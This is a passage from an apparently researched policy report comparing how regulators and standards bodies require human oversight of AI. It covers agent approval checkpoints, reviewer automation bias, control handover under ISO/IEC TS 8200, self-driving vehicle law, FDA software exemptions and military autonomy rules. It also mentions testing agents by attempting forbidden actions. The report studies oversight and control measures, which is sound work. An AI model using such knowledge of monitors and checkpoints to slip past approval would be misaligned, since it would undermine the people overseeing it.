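IMDA therefore recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. These should cover high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as sending a payment or deleting records. They should also cover unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain price. If one action in a hundred reached a checkpoint, the company with 200 agents would have 600 approval requests a day, which three people could review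 at about two minutes each.

The drawback of this approach is that nobody reviews the other 59,400 actions before they take effect. IMDA wants automated monitoring to catch anomalies among them, and systems to refuse by default any action that needs approval when no supervisor is available.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Fewer requests leave more time for each, but reviewers may still click "approve" without thinking, especially if the agent has been reliable. IMDA advises organisations to keep requests short and state the risk clearly. It also suggests that reviewers write down a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Someone who asks an agent to write software because they cannot program would struggle to check the code.

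The May update added measurements of how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. Neither measurement is conclusive, since reviewers will also seldom intervene if the agent seldom makes mistakes, and a bored reviewer can wait before clicking. An organisation could learn more by having a second expert re-examine a sample of approved actions.

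Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a system command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and can ask again if a familiar command changes in a suspicious way. Lasting approvals reduce fatigue because engineers see fewer requests, but they also reduce control because one careless approval can cover many later actions.

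### Japan: an Act without oversight duties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act, formally the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), mainly commits the state to supporting AI. It contains no duty of human oversight and no penalties. Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures under Article 7, and Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and can give businesses guidance and advice.

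Japan's detailed guidance on human control is in the non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The guidelines cover developers, providers that build AI into products or services, and "AI business users", which this report calls deployers. These groups include public bodies.

All three groups should make sure people can control AI as necessary, in proportion to the severity and likelihood of harm. To prevent unfair results, they should consider timely human intervention instead of letting AI decide alone. The ministries also recommend measures against automation bias, including training and having reviewers work out their own reasons before they approve an AI's judgement.

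Their most specific advice concerns deployers that use AI to evaluate people. A bank that consults a credit score should tell the applicant it is doing so, have a person make a reasonable judgement that takes automation bias into account, and explain the result if the applicant asks. This advice applies directly to the bank, whereas South Korea's binding duties may not. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the appendices recommend limiting AI agents to the permissions they need and including mechanisms that incorporate human judgement.

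### Australia: a named person for each system

Australia's current guidance is the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024. The earlier standard focused on deployers, while the new guidance also covers developers. It has a short version for small businesses, charities and others new to AI governance, and a longer one for governance professionals and technical experts.

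"Maintain human control" is the last of its six practices. The law firm Allens summarises this practice in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) as meaningful oversight, points at which people can override the system, training for overseers, and alternative ways to keep critical functions running if the AI fails. An electricity retailer that uses AI to handle reports of power cuts, for example, would need staff who could take the calls themselves.

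Under the longer version, organisations should also name someone accountable for human control of each AI system, define that person's authority and required skills, and provide the necessary resources. This resembles the deployer's duty in Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act. Developers and deployers should also document how they share responsibility for oversight and intervention.

### What gives the guidance force

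An organisation that ignores this guidance may still have to answer to a regulator, a customer or a court. The PDPC warns that organisations following its framework must still comply with sector-specific law in fields such as finance and healthcare. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published principles for AI in finance. These are also guidance, but banks have good reason to follow them because the Authority supervises banks.

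Buyers can turn recommendations into obligations through contracts. Japan's government took the business guidelines into account when it wrote its own rules for buying and using generative AI in May 2025. IMDA advises companies that buy agents to settle each side's obligations in the contract and to ask for features such as logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier cannot provide them, IMDA advises the buyer to consider another product or give the agent less to do.

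Existing liability law matters most after something has gone wrong. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists Australian laws that may apply to AI, including those on negligence, workplace safety, consumer protection and discrimination. If a driverless forklift injured a worker on a building site and nobody could stop it, a court might use the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But a negligence claim requires harm, so it is of little use against a company whose poor oversight has not yet hurt anyone. Australian privacy law will add transparency rules for some automated decisions from 10 December 2026.

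Testing can show whether some of the promised controls work. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published an evaluation guide and a testing tool. IMDA recommends checking before launch that an agent asks for human approval when it should. Its case study on the agent platform OpenClaw suggests attempting forbidden actions to see whether the system blocks them. These tests can show that a request reaches a reviewer, but not that the reviewer will read it.

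### Flexibility and uptake

The two Japanese ministries argue that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation. Singapore's agent framework supports the point about speed, since IMDA revised it within about four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies. The EU, by contrast, has postponed its high-risk oversight rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Guidance also lets a company focus its reviewers on the actions that could do the most damage, as Dayos did.

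The objection to voluntary guidance is that the companies most likely to neglect oversight are free to ignore it. A company can rate a harm as low, remove people from the process and face no penalty under the guidance if the rating was wrong. In the EU, by contrast, regulators will eventually be able to fine companies before anyone is harmed, despite the delay.

There is little evidence of how widely organisations follow the guidance. IMDA's agent framework includes case studies from more than a dozen organisations. These show that its advice is workable, but not how many others follow it. In Japan, the ministries say that 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had submitted reports by March 2026 under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme for developers of advanced AI. That scheme contains little about how deployers supervise the systems they use.

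In a 2025 Australian survey cited by the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had adopted the relevant practices. The share of organisations in the top category rose by four points in a year, to 12 per cent. Confidence fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, which are less likely to have staff to spare for reviewing an AI system's work. The survey predates the current guidance and covers responsible AI in general, so it cannot show how many organisations have effective human oversight, but it suggests that agreement with voluntary principles is a poor guide to what organisations do.

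## International standards and the Council of Europe treaty

Most technical standards are voluntary, like the guidance in Singapore, Japan and Australia. Expert committees write them, and companies follow them because customers or regulators expect it. A standard can settle details that a statute leaves open. For example, if a law requires a "stop" button, a standard can define a safe stop and describe how engineers should build and test it. If a standard contains requirements and not only advice, an independent auditor can certify that a company meets them.

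The international standards organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that support the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes its own AI framework. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drawn up an AI treaty, which will bind the states that ratify it.

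| Text | Subject | Status | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | Published 2022 | Providers and deployers |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Taking control of an AI system | Published 2024 | Providers and deployers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Published 2023 | Providers and deployers |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft of November 2025 | Providers and deployers |
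| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Draft of August 2026 | Mainly providers |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing the risks of AI | Published 2023, under revision | Providers and deployers |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | AI, human rights and democracy | Not in force | States |

No text in the table is for deployers alone, although they employ many of the people who oversee AI systems.

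### How control passes from machine to person

ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms used in the other ISO/IEC texts. It defines "controllability" as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. That agent can be another program, so a supplier can promise a controllable system without promising human oversight.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 builds on that definition. According to the text in iTeh Standards' *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), controllability is "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". To be controllable, a system must show its current state to the controller and accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

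Much of TS 8200 concerns the transfer of control. Suppose software runs a glass furnace and an operator needs to take over. The fuel valve and the air fan each have a control point, where someone can apply a control. The operator "engages" by taking over the control points needed for the task, and the software "disengages" by releasing them. When the transfer ends, the operator controls the valve but has not yet turned it, so a designer has to allow time for both the handover and the correction.

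A handover can also go wrong. If the software releases the valve before the operator takes it over, nobody controls the fuel. If the operator takes the valve but the software keeps the fan, they may work against each other. TS 8200 tells designers to reduce uncertainty on both sides and to consider the time and energy a transfer takes, as well as its side effects. Some side effects are irreversible, such as a crack in the furnace lining after the operator cools it too fast. In the worst case, which TS 8200 calls an "out of control state", the system can no longer receive or execute instructions. If a failed network connection caused this, a stop button that used the same connection would not work.

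These ideas suit machines better than decisions about people. In one example from TS 8200, a system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan and blocks the approval. The document treats this as a failure to operate as specified, but not necessarily as an unsafe state. An engineer might reasonably draw that distinction, but the applicant has still suffered the kind of harm that the GDPR and the AI Act address.

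TS 8200 is a technical specification, a type of document ISO and IEC use when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. Its introduction describes it mainly as guidance, but it also contains requirements and methods for testing them.

ISO/IEC 42105 will extend this work to human control and monitoring. The text reached the draft voting stage on 24 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025). Germany's public consultation on it ran until 16 February 2026, according to the German standards institute's *Information technology* (DIN, 2025). Because ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, companies will be able to follow it but not be certified as complying with it.

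### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

Companies can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI.

The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as staff responsibilities, impact assessment, event logs and responsible use. The organisation must compare its own controls with this list and justify any it leaves out. No control is dedicated to human oversight, but the accompanying guidance advises organisations to decide where in a system's life oversight belongs, and suggests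 having reviewers with authority to override the system.

A travel insurer that uses software to settle claims might name the employees who can overrule the software, train them and log their interventions to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, reports in *ISO 42001 human oversight* that auditors expect evidence of real actions, approvals and training as well as a written procedure. But the standard does not set a minimum review time per claim or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

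The certificate also does not show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft issued by the Greek standards body ELOT, points out that the Act regulates AI systems as products. CEN and CENELEC have therefore written a separate standard, EN 18286, on the quality management that the Act requires of providers.

### The European standard for Article 14

CEN and CENELEC first planned a single standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still listed it as a single standard in December 2025. The committee has since divided it. Part 1 now covers only logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date of the Part 3 draft in Germany,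 with comments due by 7 October.

Part 3 ties oversight to the provider's risk management. The provider would identify what could go wrong and how long a person would have to react, then choose and document suitable measures. The contents list that DIN published includes three kinds: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. In software that sorts repair requests for a housing association, a weekly review might be enough for dripping taps, while a report of a gas smell would need an immediate alert. The draft also has clauses on overload and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible.

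Some clauses in the draft address gaps in Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and the draft adds a clause on testing for it. Another clause concerns limits on residual risk when a provider relies on measures the deployer will carry out. Depending on its final wording, it could stop a provider from leaving a serious design flaw for the deployer's staff to catch. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. This would help the housing association, because an employee who can ignore a wrong priority may still be unable to cancel a repair visit the software has already booked.

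Clauses on remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match, cover technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed results and ways to keep the reviewers independent. For example, a system might hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has finished.

If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will have a "presumption of conformity". iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that authorities presume a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements concerned. A regulator could still show that a particular system falls short, but the provider would not have to prove from scratch that its design satisfies Article 14. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirements, and Annex ZA of the draft sets out which clauses correspond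 to which requirements.

Providers may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way. But under Article 43 of the Act, providers of biometric systems can generally assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them.

The presumption will not help deployers with their own duties. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank could buy a fully conforming system and still break Article 26 by assigning untrained people to oversee it.

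### The delay and the new EU dates

The standards are well behind schedule. According to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, the public enquiry on Part 1 was due on 12 February 2025 but began on 28 May 2026. The companion risk management standard, on which the oversight work depends, was also late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finalised that draft only in December and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry.

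The EU gave late standards as one reason for postponing its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. It was referring to the AI Act's standards as a group, so it is impossible to tell how much the oversight standard alone contributed. But the oversight standard was not ready. Under the original timetable, providers would have had to comply with Article 14 from 2 August 2026, five days before Germany published the draft of Part 3.

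The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. After the German comment period closed, the standards bodies and the Commission had less than fourteen months to address the comments, approve a final text and cite it before the first rules apply. If they miss that date, providers will have to comply without the presumption of conformity. AESIA wrote its guide for this situation and plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendment. However, following a national agency's advice has no comparable legal effect.

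### Roles and configurations in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and offers no certification. It groups its recommendations to organisations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* summarises two of these recommendations as documenting who is responsible for AI risks and defining, assessing and documenting processes for human oversight. Others cover operator training and who is responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

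NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" for the way people and a system share a task. A flood warning system, for example, could issue warnings by itself, leave uncertain cases to a forecaster, or give a second opinion after the forecaster has reached a view. Only the last arrangement begins with an independent human judgement. NIST recommends that organisations define the roles in each configuration. Unlike Singapore's guidance, its framework does not match levels of human involvement to levels of harm.

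In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST lists human-AI configuration as a separate risk. The risk includes automation bias, emotional attachment and unjustified distrust of a system. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only over-reliance. A forecaster who habitually dismisses a system's correct flood warnings would be using the override power the Act requires, with bad results.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. None of these changes concerns human oversight. The terminology may change too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. A day later NIST updated its AI topic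 page, *Super intelligence*, which still listed the framework under its old name.

A statute can give such voluntary texts legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026, named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging a deployer's risk management programme.

### Does a certificate show that oversight works?

Critics say management standards certify an organisation's procedures without checking whether its staff catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests of overseers, which take far more resources because people oversee AI in such different settings.

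The travel insurer could satisfy a checklist with a training record, a written right to override and a log of interventions, but these would not show how many wrong refusals its reviewers let through. To measure this, the insurer could add 50 claims with known errors to a month's work and count how many the reviewers corrected. The result would not apply to a competitor that used the same software with half the staff.

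Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that certify management systems, a certificate is supposed to show that the system operates effectively and can achieve the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to measure their performance and act on the results. These requirements are a fair answer to the criticism that auditors look only at paperwork, but they are less convincing on the quality of oversight, because the organisation largely chooses its own objectives. If an insurer's objective is to answer every claim within two days, its management system can be effective even while its reviewers miss most of the AI's errors. The same audit would be much more informative if the objective were to catch nine errors out of ten.

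TS 8200 also states that organisations can test whether control is effective. But it counts control as effective if the controller acts through the right control points, the control works as intended and the side effects are acceptable. An operator who wrongly overrides a correct output could meet all these conditions. The tests would show that the override works, which is necessary, but not that the operator knows when to use it.

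The European draft's clause on automation bias comes closest to meeting the criticism, because it would involve testing how people respond to the system. But a provider that runs the test before sale cannot reproduce every later customer's workload and staffing, so a regulator would still need evidence from a particular bank or insurer to know whether oversight worked there.

### A treaty that binds states

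The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to the Council of Europe. States that join must ensure that their laws and practices meet its requirements. Companies cannot be certified against the treaty, and affected people will usually have to rely on those national laws.

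Article 8 obliges states to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and risks. "Oversight" here means more than human oversight. The Council of Europe's explanatory report includes regulators, audits, certification schemes and technical standards among the possible mechanisms. A state could therefore comply with Article 8 without requiring a person to look at any individual decision.

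The articles on remedies and safeguards come closer to requiring human review. People must receive enough information to challenge a decision that an AI system made or substantially influenced, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. Where a system significantly affects human rights, states must also provide effective procedural guarantees, and the explanatory report gives human review before or after the decision as an example. If a city used software to decide which families its child protection staff should investigate, the parents would need an effective way to contest the result. But the Convention would let the state decide whether a social worker reviews each case in advance or only after a complaint.

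The Convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the Convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. According to the declarations in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will implement the obligations through the AI Act, so its main rules on human oversight by companies will start only when the Act's postponed provisions apply. States do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether.

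The Convention is not yet in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to a Council of Europe notice, the Convention takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. No EU country has signed separately, but 15 other signatories, including Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, are member states whose ratification would count. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect until April 2027.

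Once the Convention enters into force, representatives of the parties will meet to review how states carry out their obligations and to make recommendations. The Convention does not provide for fines like those in the AI Act. A government that left people with no effective way to challenge AI-assisted decisions would face criticism from the other parties and, where its national law allowed, claims in its own courts.

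## Vehicles, medical devices and weapons: oversight where a person may not be able to act in time

A car at 100 km/h covers about 27.8 metres every second. If its software meets a situation it cannot handle and gives the person in the driver's seat ten seconds to take over, the car could travel about 278 metres before they do. At that speed, it would reach a lorry stopped 100 metres ahead in under four seconds, perhaps before the person had put down their phone. If the car braked hard by itself, it could stop in roughly 55 metres.

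When a person cannot act in time, a power to intervene protects nobody, so human control has to take other forms. People can limit the system in advance, for example by letting it drive only on motorways in dry weather. They can design a safe fallback, so that the car slows down and stops if nobody takes over. They can also supervise cars remotely, but this only helps with problems that leave enough time to act, such as when a car has stopped at roadworks and cannot find a way past. Under controllability standards, designers should also consider how long a transfer of control takes.

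Some medical devices and weapons must also act within seconds. The rules for all three fields move part of the oversight away from the moment of action, but they place responsibility on different people.

### What each level of automation asks of the driver

Engineers usually describe automated driving by six levels, which the professional association SAE International defined.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
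|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions and asks for help when it needs it | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing while the system drives |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

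The handover is hardest at Level 3, because the person is allowed to stop watching the road but must still be ready to drive. At Level 2, the person should already be watching, though someone whose car has steered correctly for an hour may have stopped paying attention. At Level 4, no handover is needed, and the software is responsible for stopping the car safely.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

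The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses its own test instead of these levels. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can do this safely and legally. A Level 2 car does not qualify because its driver has to watch constantly. A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but a car that needs such a person for its immediate safety is not self-driving under the UK Act.

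Ministers must set out the required level of safety in a statement of principles, and must consult representatives of businesses, road users and road safety groups. In setting the principles, they must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

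Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for the way it drives (SHMA, a law firm, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). This company will usually be the manufacturer or developer (CMS, also a law firm, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). It therefore remains responsible for its software's driving decisions years after the sale.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a person who may need to take over the vehicle the "user-in-charge". It defines this as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature is engaged. For example, a commuter reading in the driver's seat while the car drives itself would commit no offence if the car ran a red light, because a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives.

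Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), limits the immunity. The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control within a set period, and the immunity does not cover anything that happens after that period ends. If the commuter slept through the demand and the car then broke the speed limit, the police could treat the commuter as responsible. Although the law holds the user responsible, the government must also be satisfied, before authorising the feature, that the period is long enough and that the vehicle can deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

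A user who does take over may find the car already in a dangerous situation. If the car entered a bend too fast and the commuter could not keep it in its lane, the immunity would still apply, provided that the commuter drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. But the immunity covers only the manner of driving, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit a drink-driving offence.

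Other vehicles, such as a delivery van that travels empty, will have no user-in-charge. The authorised company remains responsible for how the van drives, and a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The company would be at fault if the van stopped on a level crossing because its software misread the road markings, while the operator would be at fault if the van sent an alert and nobody in the control room answered. This split resembles the EU's division between provider and deployer, although one company may hold both roles.

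The provisions on users-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The government said in June 2025 that it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until those provisions apply, a person in the driver's seat cannot rely on the new immunity.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

National laws determine who is liable, while UN vehicle rules cover vehicle design and approval. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply even to vehicles without a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

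The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including the UK, Japan and EU members. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a group of countries, including the United States and China, that must then decide whether to write it into their own law.

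Neither text relies on a driver to catch the system's mistakes. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely, and report on how the system performs after launch. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes similar requirements in the regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale.

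A safety case can cover dangers that no human supervisor could prevent, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, but only if the manufacturer has thought of them. The forum was still changing the requirements for fallback and data recording in June. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

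Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so UN Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late December 2026. In the EU, the regulation will matter more for cars than the AI Act will, because the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law. South Korea also relies largely on sector rules for self-driving cars.

### When a clinician can check the software

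An implanted defibrillator also has to act without a person approving each shock. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, when the patient may already be unconscious. A doctor sets its thresholds in advance and reads its records afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve such a device before it can be sold.

Much medical software only advises a clinician, who may have time to check the advice. Congress exempted some of it from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must meet four criteria, which another law firm sets out in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026):

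- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

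Software that meets all four criteria does not need FDA review before sale, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Human review is therefore a ground for exemption under FDA rules, as it is in California and South Korea.

A program that suggests antibiotics illustrates the fourth criterion. One version names a drug and shows the treatment guideline, the patient's kidney results and the allergy that ruled out penicillin. A doctor can check each of these, so this version is probably not a device. Another version uses a model whose workings nobody can explain and shows only the name of the drug. Because the doctor can't check the reasons for the suggestion, the FDA would probably regulate this version as a device, and its developer would generally need clearance or approval before selling it.

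The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do. Even if a hospital's doctors accepted every antibiotic suggestion without opening the guideline, the program would still not be a device. California's privacy rules are stricter on this point because they depend on what reviewers actually do. The FDA generally regulates products and not the practice of medicine, which may explain why the test covers only design and intended use.

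Human review also does not exempt every kind of software. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it remains a device even if a radiologist studies every scan before making a diagnosis.

### How the 2026 guidance treats time pressure

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to decide whether to seek clearance.

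One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated this as a reason to regulate a program, partly because a single answer encourages automation bias. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to add implausible alternatives. But a doctor who sees only one answer may find it harder to notice that the program has overlooked another, and the developer is the first to judge whether any other option is appropriate.

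According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. For example, a program might use laboratory results to estimate the risk of kidney failure. A specialist planning next month's treatment can compare the program's reasoning with the patient's history, but an emergency doctor who must act within two minutes cannot, even with the same explanation on the screen. The same calculation could therefore be exempt in the first setting and part of a regulated device in the second.

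This approach reflects the fact that people can't use an explanation they have no time to read. But the National Law Review points out that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical, so developers may struggle to predict which rules apply.

The exemption also leaves the clinician as the main check on a program whose accuracy the FDA has not examined. That is reasonable if the clinician can easily verify the advice and has time to do so. It is a weak safeguard on a busy ward, and US device law does not require the hospital to provide more staff. In the EU, by contrast, diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under medical device law will also count as a high-risk AI system from August 2028, which adds a requirement for human oversight.

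### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of its oversight duties apply to a purely military drone. In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomous weapons first issued in 2012. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

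The directive permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a person does not have to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

For example, a commander might send a drone to search an area of 25 square kilometres for two hours and destroy any enemy radar it finds. The commander exercises judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, but does not see each radar before the drone hits it. If ambulance crews parked beside a radar after the launch, nobody would reconsider the strike unless the drone could detect them or contact its operator. With a human in the loop, an officer would look at the image and decide whether to strike.

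The directive deals with this danger mainly through design and testing. Weapons must undergo realistic tests and complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

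Some defensive weapons do not need that approval, because they protect ships and bases from attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond. A missile flying at 900 metres per second crosses the last nine kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. An operator can switch on the ship's defences, watch them and turn them off, but can hardly assess each incoming missile. The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. The US government's civilian AI rules similarly accept safety mechanisms that must act before a person could approve the action.

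The word "appropriate" suits such different weapons better than a single rule would, but it makes a breach hard to prove because the directive sets no minimum amount of human involvement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If this means that someone approves each target, it contradicts the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. It is true only in the looser sense that a person decides to activate the weapon.

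The directive also covers only weapons, not software that suggests targets to officers. NOTUS cites reports that the AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers can work at once. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their data labelled as a military site, reportedly because the information was out of date. It is unclear whether AI contributed, but an officer who relied on the same label could have approved the strike without noticing the mistake.

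### The 2026 dispute over the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and must then review the directive every year. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor it and take corrective action, but does not specify when a person must approve an attack.

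The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. This followed a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The government understandably wants systems that a supplier cannot switch off during a battle. The clause also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault can warn the military but cannot stop the system.

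Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon in a letter what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and how the department would stop enemies from manipulating weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that the memorandum showed "a lot more continuity" than change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

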